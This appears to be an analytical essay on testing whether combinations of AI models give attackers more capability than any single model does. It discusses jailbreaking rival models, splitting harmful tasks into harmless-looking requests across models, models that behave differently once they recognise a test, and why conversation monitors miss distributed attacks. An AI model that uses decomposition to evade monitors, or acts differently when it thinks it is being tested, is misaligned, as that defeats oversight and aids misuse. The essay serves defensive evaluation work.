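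Suppose the adversary completes 12% of tasks with the safeguarded model and 15% with the unrestricted one. Better jailbreaks or better ways of splitting up the tasks could then add only about three percentage points, as long as the red team used the unrestricted model as effectively as possible. If the adversary instead completes 60% with the unrestricted model, the 12% is much less reassuring, because a more skilful attacker might get far closer to 60%.

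For an ideal attacker, success with the unrestricted model is an upper bound on success with the safeguarded one. But a real red team may use even the unrestricted model badly, so the measured bound can be too low. It is still more trustworthy than the result with the safeguarded model, because the red team doesn't have to disguise its requests. The bound can also be much too high, because an unrestricted model will do the harmful part itself, while a real attacker may have to leave that part to a weaker model.

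Removing refusals can also damage a model. Kaunismaa and colleagues checked for this on 20 harmless chemistry tasks, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87 out of 8 before the change and 0.81 after it. The difference is negligible, but both scores are so low that damage to harder skills might not have shown up.

A developer often has a helpful-only version of its own model, but rarely one of a rival's. Such a version would do everything the rival's safeguards are meant to prevent, so the rival has good security reasons not to share it, as well as commercial ones. When the companion is a rival's closed model $c$, the developer can therefore measure only $V(\{n^*, c\})$, whereas a full upper bound would be $V(\{n^*, c^*\})$, with both models unrestricted. If the pair fails the test, the companion's refusals may be why, and a better jailbreak of the companion might reverse the result.

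Kaunismaa and colleagues had no unrestricted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though several of them worked at Anthropic. They used a jailbroken version and checked whether the jailbreak made its answers worse. On the same 20 harmless tasks, Claude scored 2.85 with the jailbreak and 2.75 without it, so the jailbreak did no obvious damage. Any red team can run this check on a rival's model, but it can't show whether the jailbroken model holds back on harmful tasks. The red team should therefore also try replacing the rival's model with a helpful-only model of its own that has similar abilities.

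### Testing with other companies' models

A red team that pays for ordinary access to a rival's model may break the rival's rules. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their questions violate several providers' content restrictions. If a provider's terms forbid customers from training other models on its answers, the red team also can't train a student model on them for a test.

If a rival developer bans the red team's account in the middle of a study, the ban can distort the results. If a combination succeeds on 24 of the first 120 tasks and the rival then closes the account, the success rate is 20% on the tasks attempted, but 12% if the red team counts the remaining 80 as failures. Either figure might be right, depending on whether a real attacker could open another account, so the report should give both. Getting the rival's written permission in advance is better. The agreement should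 prevent automatic bans, and the red team can record when one would have happened.

The rival's model may also change during the study, since its provider can update the filters at any time without changing the model's name. If a red team tests single models in March and combinations in April, any change in between will look like part of the uplift. Running all the conditions in random order over the same period prevents this.

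The red team can also look for changes directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where there should be no difference. A red team can adapt this by sending the same 100 prompts at the start and end of the study. That would probably be enough to detect a change if the share of prompts the model answers fell from 50% to 30%. Reliably detecting a fall to 45% would take about 1,600 prompts, or fewer if the model usually treats the same prompt the same way. If the answers change, the red team should repeat the affected comparisons, since it can't tell which earlier results would still hold.

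### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when something in the task suggests a test, such as an invented company or a suspiciously tidy scenario. Suppose a model recognises 40% of the tasks as tests, and attackers succeed on 5% of those and 25% of the others. The measured success rate is

$$0.4 \times 5\% + 0.6 \times 25\% = 17\%$$

but real attackers, whose requests don't look like tests, would succeed 25% of the time.

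A model that recognises it is being tested can make combination uplift look larger or smaller than it is. An openly harmful request for a complete attack plan looks more like a test than an ordinary programming question does. If the model under test is more cautious with the open request, the single-model score will be too low and the combination will appear to add more than it does. But in a long attack, the model directing the others may see the whole scenario and recognise the test, which would lower the combination's score.

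The red team can search the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspect a test, and report success separately for attempts with and without them. This only partly solves the problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and tasks that look artificial may also be harder or easier than the others. A better check is to write some tasks in two versions, one plain and one with realistic files and background, and give both to the single model and the combination. If the uplift differs a lot between versions, the red team should rely mainly on the realistic ones.

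### Results that outsiders can't check

Kaunismaa and colleagues withheld their exact tasks, their keyword lists and some of their prompts, and Brown and colleagues decided to release their questions only under controlled access, so most readers can't check whether the tasks were realistic or the reference answers correct. Researchers have good reason to keep hazardous tasks private. Publishing the questions could also put them in the training data of later models and make those models look more capable than they are.

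Controlled access lets a few trusted reviewers repeat a test. For everyone else, a team can publish a set of harmless tasks that goes through the same process. Kaunismaa and colleagues did something close to this when they derived tasks from a journal with about 2,000 published procedures. Outsiders could rerun such a set to check the adversary and the grader, but they would learn nothing about refusals and would have to trust that the harmful tasks work the same way.

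A team can also publish the result of every attempt without revealing any of the tasks. For 48 pairings and 200 tasks, this would be a table of 9,600 ones and zeros, with a code number for each task and a label for each group of related tasks. Outsiders could use it to run paired comparisons, correct the standard errors and estimate how much of the top pairing's score was due to luck. The comparison of Claude 3 Haiku's partners remains unresolved because the published tables give only totals.

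## Do developers test combinations, and do any rules require it?

Developers already test one kind of combination, in which another model writes jailbreaks for the new one. Their capability tests mostly measure what the new model can do by itself. California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice both make other models relevant to a developer's risk assessment, but neither explicitly requires developers to test their models together with others.

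### Second models in OpenAI's tests

Developers publish many of their pre-release results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety framework. At least four of the tests it reports involve other models or several agents, in very different ways.

| Test | Other models or agents | What the result shows |
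|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Attacker models write the prompts | Whether Astra refuses |
| DNA design | A free design program competes with Astra | Whether Astra's designs are better |
| Rebuilding biological AI models | Astra makes the other models | Whether Astra can produce a specialised tool |
| Attacking a browser and an operating system | Up to 64 helper agents work under Astra | What Astra achieves with a team |

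The jailbreak tests count as combinations under Jones and colleagues' threat model, with a companion model writing the attacks. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts from attacker models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data. OpenAI also used attackers that read each of Astra's replies before trying again. When the budget was $n$ attempts, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran these demanding tests without the filters that protect the public version.

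They can't detect decomposition, though. In the tests with adaptive attackers, harmless answers even improved Astra's score.

The DNA test compared Astra with Ledidi, a free design program, but did not test them together. Astra designed sequences for gene-controlling proteins to bind to, and OpenAI counted how often its designs beat Ledidi's. Astra won about 11% of 550 tasks, far below the 90% that OpenAI had chosen as a warning level. But an attacker who ran both on every task and could tell which design was better would improve on Ledidi in about 62 cases. They might do better if Astra revised Ledidi's designs. OpenAI has since retired the test because its scores came from another model's predictions, not laboratory results. A replacement could measure whether Astra and Ledidi together beat Ledidi alone.

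SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, measured how well Astra could rebuild biological AI models from published papers. The version without biological safeguards reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. An attacker can use a model with this skill to build new models to combine with it, much as an attacker can train another model on a safeguarded model's answers. A red team that tests only with tools already available for download may therefore underestimate what an attacker will have.

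Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights three new biology tests. In the first, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the second, it develops new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out "on its own". All three are single-model tests, although the second is also relevant to whether the model could build tools for an attacker.

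OpenAI also treats the training of student models as a safety problem. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published three days after GPT-6.2 Astra, lists two measures of progress: how well a model resists attempts to extract its reasoning, and how well the company detects and stops organised campaigns. Both measure how hard it is for an attacker to get training data. A developer would need a further test, like the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, to learn what a student model could do after training on that data.

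### An exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5.

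These estimates show how much time Mythos saved beyond what other models would have only if "without Mythos" still allowed the use of Opus 5.5 and other companies' models. If "without Mythos" meant using no AI at all, Mythos probably saved much less time than estimated.

In the exercise, Mythos also cited only loosely relevant papers and overestimated how new its ideas were, and no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz considers it unlikely that this release made the decisive difference, but he expects that someone will eventually "overcome the ways these models fail" and doubts that this kind of exercise would reveal it in advance. Adding a second model is one obvious thing to try, though it would help only if that model misjudged novelty differently from Mythos.

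Anthropic could test a combination by giving some of the teams a second developer's model. Sixteen people per scenario is far too few to measure the uplift precisely, but expert graders could still see whether the typical mistakes had disappeared.

### Thresholds for one model at a time

Company safety frameworks mostly consist of commitments to add certain protections or restrict a model's release if its measured capabilities cross a threshold. Zhang reports that nearly all the frameworks published by April 2026 had such thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

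The wording of a threshold can leave out combinations of models. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. If two models can meet either condition only together, neither has crossed the threshold on a literal reading. But OpenAI also describes the threshold in terms of what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", and a companion model could reasonably count as a tool. OpenAI could resolve this ambiguity by adding a sentence to its framework.

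Frameworks also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI's 2025 framework measures how much a model helps novices in biology and chemistry compared with the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. That baseline is fixed, so a developer can't justify a release by pointing to what rival models can already do. Meta's 2025 framework set its highest threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If any of several models could supply the missing part of a dangerous combination, none of them uniquely enables the scenario, so a developer could conclude that its own model falls below the threshold. Neither comparison covers an attacker who uses the new model and its rivals together.

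Even a good combination test has little effect if nobody has decided what result would matter. Mowshowitz complains that the biology scores of Anthropic's models keep rising while the company has not clearly said what score would trigger the next threshold. Stating that score would be even more important for a combination test, because readers have no earlier results to compare it with.

### What the law requires

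Zhang observes that governments have mostly required companies to be open about their risk management and have let them choose the technical methods. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, takes this approach. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, so harm from a combination can count if the model did. The obvious way to test for a material contribution is to rerun the attack without the model, but the law doesn't prescribe this or any other test. It also has no rule for judging a model that contributed to an attack when another model could have replaced it.

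The same definition also excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model of the kind this law regulates. A developer can't rely on this exclusion merely because a competitor's model gives the same answer. On this point, California's baseline is stricter than one that compares a model with everything now on the market.

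The law requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so they have to test combinations only if their frameworks promise it. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter lists "interactions with other AI models" among the sources of serious risk, and counts other models among the tools a model may have access to. A company that signs the code therefore has to consider other models when it looks for risks.

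The code could also be read as implying combination tests, because it says evaluators should match what realistic attackers could get out of a model. Attackers already use several models, so a red team that gives its simulated attacker only one may fall short of that standard. But the passage is about bringing out the abilities of the model under test, and a developer could answer that good prompting and fine-tuning are enough. A regulator who wants combination tests would do better to require them explicitly.

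One of the code's exemptions could make such tests less likely. A developer doesn't need an independent evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to one it has already assessed, and benchmark scores are part of that judgement. Similar scores don't show that the new model is equally safe in combination with other models.

The US standards institute NIST has published draft guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1. The guidance is voluntary, including its recommendations about other models.

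### One report per model

Public testing also tends to cover one model at a time. In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks and 78 reports, each report on a single model. In its test of biological safeguards, a single jailbreak attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the figures were 1.4% and 5.7%.

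These numbers help a red team judge how hard it would be to jailbreak each model. Real attackers can try more than once, so their chance of eventual success may be much higher. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 45% of the time. In practice, attempts aren't independent, and the provider may ban the account first. The rates also don't cover decomposition.

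Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models. According to figures published with the November 2026 competition, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants, about one in four, had broken any model, with more than 157,000 successes between them. Skill at jailbreaking evidently varies widely, so a companion model that writes jailbreaks might help the other three quarters most.

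The tracker couldn't cover every combination, since 78 models form 3,003 pairs. It could instead pair each model with the same unrestricted model on the same tasks and add the result to that model's report. This would take 78 tests and show which safeguarded models most help a typical unrestricted model complete the tasks. Gray Swan would have to replace the unrestricted model as better ones appeared, and retest the older models to keep the scores comparable.

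### Frameworks for open-weight models

The framework written by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI (Tse et al.) covers only open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in dangerous fields, to avoid burdening the many smaller open projects. That scope is sensible for most purposes, but it leaves out small unrestricted models that could complete a harmful task that a stronger model began. Developers of the stronger models are in a better position to watch for this, since they can test each promising small model together with their own.

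Tse and colleagues estimate risk along four dimensions: the environment in which people use the model, the people who might misuse it, the abilities it gives them, and how well society can withstand the harm. Companion models fit best under the environment, which includes the infrastructure around a model. They would also affect the abilities an attacker gains, because those depend on what the attacker uses with the model.

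The framework recommends more cautious thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. This extra margin could also allow for future models that people might combine with an open-weight model. Deciding how wide to make it requires measuring how much newer models have added to the capabilities of older ones in the past. A developer could estimate this by testing a year-old open-weight model in combination with each strong model released since.

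### Who should run the tests?

Developers are the natural choice to run the first round of testing. They have access to the model for longest, can use a version without safeguards, and already have hazardous tasks and people to grade the results. But they usually lack unrestricted versions of their competitors' models, and they have a commercial interest in a reassuring result.

Independent evaluators have less of that interest, but they often have very little time. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

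The model changed during those weeks. With OpenAI's biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused SecureBio's requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with all the public safeguards had refused throughout. How much a safeguarded model contributes to a combination depends on what it refuses, so any combination test run in October would have needed repeating in November, with one week left before the final report.

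An evaluator can prepare by building the adversary and choosing companion models while testing the previous model, so that it only has to run the planned comparison when the near-final version arrives. SecureBio also had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without any biological safeguards. With similar access to a second company's model, an evaluator could measure what the two models achieve together without safeguards, which neither company can easily do alone.

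Government institutes may get that access more easily, since companies are more likely to trust a state body when a competitor is involved. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz lists its work alongside a report on the model's capabilities by the evaluator METR. An institute that holds models from several companies could keep the older versions and test each new model in combination with them. It would need an agreement about what to tell each company, because the result for a pair reveals something about both models. One solution is to give each developer the full record of its own model's part in the attack and only a summary of the rest.

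The developer could search widely for dangerous combinations, an independent evaluator could repeat the most important comparison on the near-final version, and an institute could test the pairs that need unrestricted models from two companies.

### Is it worth the cost?

The number of attempts is manageable. With a shortlist of seven companions and four strategies, screening all 112 combinations on 20 tasks each takes 2,240 attempts. Testing the best combination against the best single model on 200 new tasks takes 400 more. By comparison, OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in one simulation to look for misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra. Misuse attempts may be longer and need more careful grading, but experts could compare 200 pairs of answers for about $34,000 at the rate Kaunismaa and colleagues paid.

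A stronger objection is that a good single-model test may make the combination test unnecessary. Let $n^*$ be the new model without safeguards and $w$ a companion that can't do any part of the task that $n^*$ can't do. For an ideal attacker, adding $w$ to $n^*$ then achieves nothing, so

$$V(\{n, w\}) \le V(\{n^*, w\}) = V(\{n^*\})$$

If the unrestricted model fails almost every task by itself, the safeguarded model and the companion working together will fail them too. The developer can then spend its money on checking the single-model result.

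The argument has two gaps. The companion may be better than the new model at some part of the task, as a biological design tool often is, and then the equality doesn't hold. Or the unrestricted model may succeed often, and then the bound is of little use. In tests on real software, for example, GPT-6 Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours and adapted it to the official release in another 12. The developer of such a model depends on its safeguards and needs to know how much of the ability an attacker can still obtain through harmless-looking requests, which a combination test measures directly.

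This suggests that a developer should test combinations if a companion model has a skill that the new model lacks, or if the new model would be dangerous without its safeguards. The developer can skip these tests if the new model is weak in a field and has no companion with complementary skills.

Single-model tests need more work. OpenAI retired a test of protein binding partly because the name of a setting in the test environment revealed how many answers were correct, and some training versions of the model noticed. On ExploitBench, a test of known software flaws, Astra got full marks, but in at least one task it succeeded by recalling a different flaw from the one it was given. A combination test on the same tasks would have the same problems. It makes sense to fix the tasks first, then use them for both kinds of test.

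The money could also be spent on society's own defences instead. In Zhang's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes these as the last of four layers of protection, after training, deployment controls and monitoring. A repaired software flaw stays repaired whichever models an attacker combines. But tests can also contribute to defence. OpenAI's experts had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it found, and the company passed the findings to the software's maintainers. A combination test would give defenders the same benefit if it uncovered flaws that no single model finds.

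Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian members of parliament that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This limit also applies to tests of model combinations, which is a reason to begin with a small test.

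## What should follow when a combination proves dangerous?

The right response depends on what the new model contributed to the attack. If it produced something openly harmful, perhaps because another model wrote a jailbreak for it, the developer can strengthen the new model's refusals, as after any other failed test. That won't help with an open-weight model, because attackers can remove the refusals. The hardest case is when the new model gave only harmless answers and another model used them to cause harm.

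In that case, there is no single question that the model should have refused to answer. The developer could prevent the misuse by training the model to refuse such questions anyway, but most of the people who ask them are honest, and they would be refused too.

Half-refusals, like those GPT-5.2 gave in the experiment by Liao and colleagues, may be worse still, because the honest user gets a poor answer and the attacker may get an adequate one.

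### Restricting a narrow capability

The developer can often respond better by finding out which answers the attack depended on. The red team has a record of every request in the attack, so it can block one kind of request at a time, let the adversary adapt, and see which blocks lower the success rate. If the attack depends on a few specialised questions, a filter can block them with little effect on honest users.

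Narrow filters are already in use. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for some of its models in May 2025 and reports that other companies have since added similar filters related to biological weapons. A filter against combinations may have to cover questions further from the weapon, which would affect more honest people. In the chemistry experiment, student models learned most from answers on closely related topics, which gives some hope that the filter won't have to be much broader. But a narrow filter won't stop an attack that needs only general programming or reasoning.

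### Verified access for professionals

A developer can verify users' identities and keep a restricted capability available to those who need it for their work. It can also give them access before other users. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers exploited them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* (2026).

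Such checks favour people with an employer and a professional record. A student or an independent security researcher may have an equally good reason to ask but no easy way to prove it. Verification also can't guarantee that a user is honest, and an approved user may let someone else use the account.

### Watching for patterns

A developer can look for users whose questions add up to something harmful, instead of blocking harmless questions. Brown and colleagues tested how well a monitor could do this. They split two sets of questions into pieces: hazardous questions from their own benchmark, which safeguarded models refuse, and WMDP questions, which the same models answer. The monitor then had to tell pieces of refused questions from pieces of answered ones.

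The table gives the area under the detection curve, which is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the monitor judged | Monitor | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Small filter without special training | 0.60 |
| One request | Small filter trained on examples of the attack | 0.76 |
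| One request | Larger model | 0.71 |
| A user's most suspicious requests | Trained small filter | 0.79 |
| A user's most suspicious requests | Larger model | 0.86 |

The trained filter reached 0.89 on jailbreaks, so pieces of a split task are harder to spot than jailbreaks. Access to a user's history helped the larger model much more than the small filter, probably because the larger model is better at working out how separate requests fit together.

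Even a monitor that scores 0.86 can raise mostly false alarms. When Brown and colleagues set the monitors to catch 90% of harmful cases, and one request in 100 was harmful, 98.5% of the alarms from judging single requests were false, compared with 87% of those from judging histories. Both proportions would be higher on a service where attackers were rarer than in the test.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, not to ban anyone. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a test meant to detect groups of accounts that collect training data. Honest groups that ran a standard set of maths problems through several accounts set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did.

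Looking more closely has drawbacks. Liao and colleagues point out that a company would have to keep and search sensitive conversations, and might mistake an honest user's unrelated questions for parts of a harmful plan. They built a search tool that takes one piece of a split task and looks for the others among 50,000 ordinary queries. Its top result was another piece of the same task 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when they added similar questions from different tasks, which are the kind that honest professionals in the same field would ask.

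### What one company can see

Monitors do much better when they can follow an attack to its end. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on transcripts in which a single AI agent received the pieces of a harmful task and carried it out. The monitors reached an area under the curve of 0.95 on these attacks, but they were poor at identifying when the harm began.

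When an attacker uses several models, no provider has a transcript of the whole attack. The plan and the harmful last step may be on the attacker's computer, while the provider of the strong model receives only the questions in between. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built an example of this. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, was given the full goal of a hacking exercise and passed pieces of the work to copies of GPT-5.2. Their monitor covered only GPT-5.2's part. Alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard exercises, but with GPT-5.2's help it solved 37% to 40%.

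They then tried a monitor that groups related conversations from different accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 66% of attacks, compared with 55% for an ordinary monitor. Both refused about 1.5% of the harmless conversations, which would be 15,000 refusals a day on a service with a million harmless conversations a day. They conclude that grouping conversations helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that such monitoring is weak when a service cannot link the requests to one user.

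Stronger identity checks would make requests easier to link. Brown and colleagues suggest in the earlier paper that AI companies could verify identities or payments, and perhaps build on the checks banks already make. Honest users would give up some privacy, and people without the right documents might lose access.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose recording which components of known harmful projects each user has obtained, and raising an alarm once a user has enough of them. Harmless conversations don't dilute this record, as they would an average of the user's behaviour. But experts have to list the components in advance, and even with perfect identification, the record would omit anything a user gets from another company's model or a private one. A provider could lower the alarm threshold to allow for these omissions, but that would cause more false alarms.

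### Warnings between companies

Companies could fill part of the gap by sharing what they find. All members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. By February 2026, they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum provides a confidential channel and legal arrangements to keep the exchanges within competition law.

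The agreement doesn't clearly cover dangerous combinations. The Forum's examples of vulnerabilities are jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways around safeguards, but decomposition may not bypass any safeguard. The agreement also covers "capabilities of concern", which could include a combination if members agree to count what two models can do only when used together.

A more serious limitation is that the Forum does not include the Chinese developers of many leading open-weight models. In testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has said it intends to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

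A warning is most useful to the companies that host strong models, because they can restrict the answers that the open-weight companion needs. The companion's developer can't change the copies already in circulation, though it might prepare its next release differently. The warning could describe which kinds of request mattered and what the companion did with the answers, but leave out the prompts and the harmful result, because a leaked full account would let others reproduce that result.

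Such a warning should also be separate from any duty to report incidents, since a successful test is not an attack. Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues in an issue brief that confusing information-sharing with incident reporting can produce systems that are too broad to act on or too narrow for useful oversight.

### Delaying release or withholding the weights

Delaying release helps if the developer uses the time to reduce the danger, for instance by training a filter or letting defenders repair software. Otherwise, delay may make things worse, because the companion models keep improving. The developer should therefore decide at the start what has to change before release.

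Developers' safety frameworks have become more flexible about what follows a dangerous result. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to these frameworks, quotes one that originally ruled out external release of any model rated "high" risk. A later version allows release if the developer has put protections in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate. This is reasonable, but after a dangerous combination result, the developer would have to confirm the reduction by testing the same combination again, because better refusals could improve the model's own test results without reducing what the models can do together.

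If the new model is dangerous because attackers could retrain it or run it in private, the surest response is to withhold its weights. This hurts researchers who need to study the model's internals and organisations that can't send their data to an outside company, but the developer can still serve many other users by hosting the model. The developer can also publish the weights later, but can't take them back once they are published. Withholding them achieves much less if an equally useful open-weight model is already available.

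### Weighing a finding against the benefits

Testing combinations will show that many useful models contribute something to an attack. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model whose only ability is explaining information well. It could help someone misuse a weaker model by summarising server logs that the weaker model can't understand. The same skill helps programmers fix bugs and notice malicious activity. Jones and colleagues want developers to weigh the benefits of such a capability against its risks, and hope that testing combinations will help them estimate the risks more accurately.

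A rough calculation can help. Suppose attackers make $a$ serious attempts a year, a restriction lowers their success rate by $\Delta V$, and each success does harm $H$. The restriction also blocks $b$ honest requests a year, each worth $c$ on average. It is worth having if

$$a \, \Delta V \, H > b \, c$$

Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year, and the restriction lowers their success rate from 50% to 20%, which prevents three successes. If it also blocks two million honest requests worth a dollar each, it is worthwhile if one success would do more than about $670,000 of damage. By this measure, the restriction would be a mistake if the attackers only deface websites, but clearly justified if they might start an epidemic. These numbers are invented, and a real developer would know $a$ and $H$ only very roughly, but the calculation still shows how far off the developer's estimates would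 have to be to change the decision.

A red team can measure $\Delta V$ directly, as long as it lets the adversary switch to other models after the restriction. If a rival's model gives the same answers, $\Delta V$ may be close to zero, and the restriction would make the model less useful to honest users for little benefit. In that case, approaching the rival about a joint restriction makes more sense than imposing one alone.

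### When to test again

A sound decision to release a model can become unsound when any developer later releases another model that can be combined with it. Jones and colleagues call for testing to continue after release but don't say which new systems should prompt another round, and testing the model with every new system would be impractical.

Some companies reassess risk mainly on a fixed schedule. Anthropic's policy used to require a comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable, which it defined as at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute". *Silent Revision* found that regular risk reports had replaced this trigger, and that Anthropic's announcement of the reports didn't mention dropping it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the reports appear every three to six months and cover all the company's public models. They assess both overall and marginal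 risk, so combination results would fit naturally in them. But open-weight models are only about three months behind the frontier on general benchmarks, so six months is a long gap between reports.

Google DeepMind has committed to updating its list of risk areas at least once a year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the company for not explaining how a new risk discovered after release would lead to further analysis.

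Several researchers favour reassessing risks in response to events rather than on fixed dates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants couldn't agree how often developers should update their risk models. They generally agreed that an update should follow new evidence, such as a significantly more capable model, a new kind of attack or a new test result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that people who design an evaluation should state in advance what would require them to reconsider it. Tse and colleagues also use triggers, but theirs are changes to the developer's own model.

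None of these proposals is specifically about combinations. The table shows one way a developer could adapt them, with three triggers and a response for each. A hosted model is one that users can reach only through the developer's service.

| Trigger | If the older model is hosted | If its weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| A new open-weight leader in a dangerous field | Test it as planner and finisher, with its refusals removed. If the pair is dangerous, restrict the answers it needs | Test the two together. If they are dangerous, warn defenders and take the result into account before publishing another model |
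| A new frontier model from any company | Test it as an adviser. If the older model does the harmful part, strengthen its refusals | Test it as an adviser and as a teacher. If the pair is dangerous, ask the new model's developer to restrict its help |
| A new tool, such as a biological design program | Test whether the older model lets a novice use it. If so, limit that help to verified professionals | Run the same test. If the result is bad, ask the tool's maker to control access, if it still can |

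If the older model's weights are public, its developer can do little except warn others. The developer of a new hosted model can do much more, because it can find the problem before release and change its own model. It should therefore test its model in combination with widely used older open-weight models, even if they look too weak to matter.

A red team can retest without repeating every test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that large studies with people can take months, and that requiring them too often could bring evaluation to a halt. It recommends using data on older models to forecast the risk from new ones. An automated test could serve as a first check. If a red team already has seven companions and four strategies, adding one companion creates 32 new combinations of the kind it screened before. Trying each on 20 tasks takes 640 attempts, while the original screen took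 2,240. The team would need a study with people only if a promising result held up on new tasks.

A developer could write these triggers into its published framework, which would make them binding under California's law. It should also limit how far attackers' success may rise above the level it accepted at release, because small increases could otherwise add up unnoticed.
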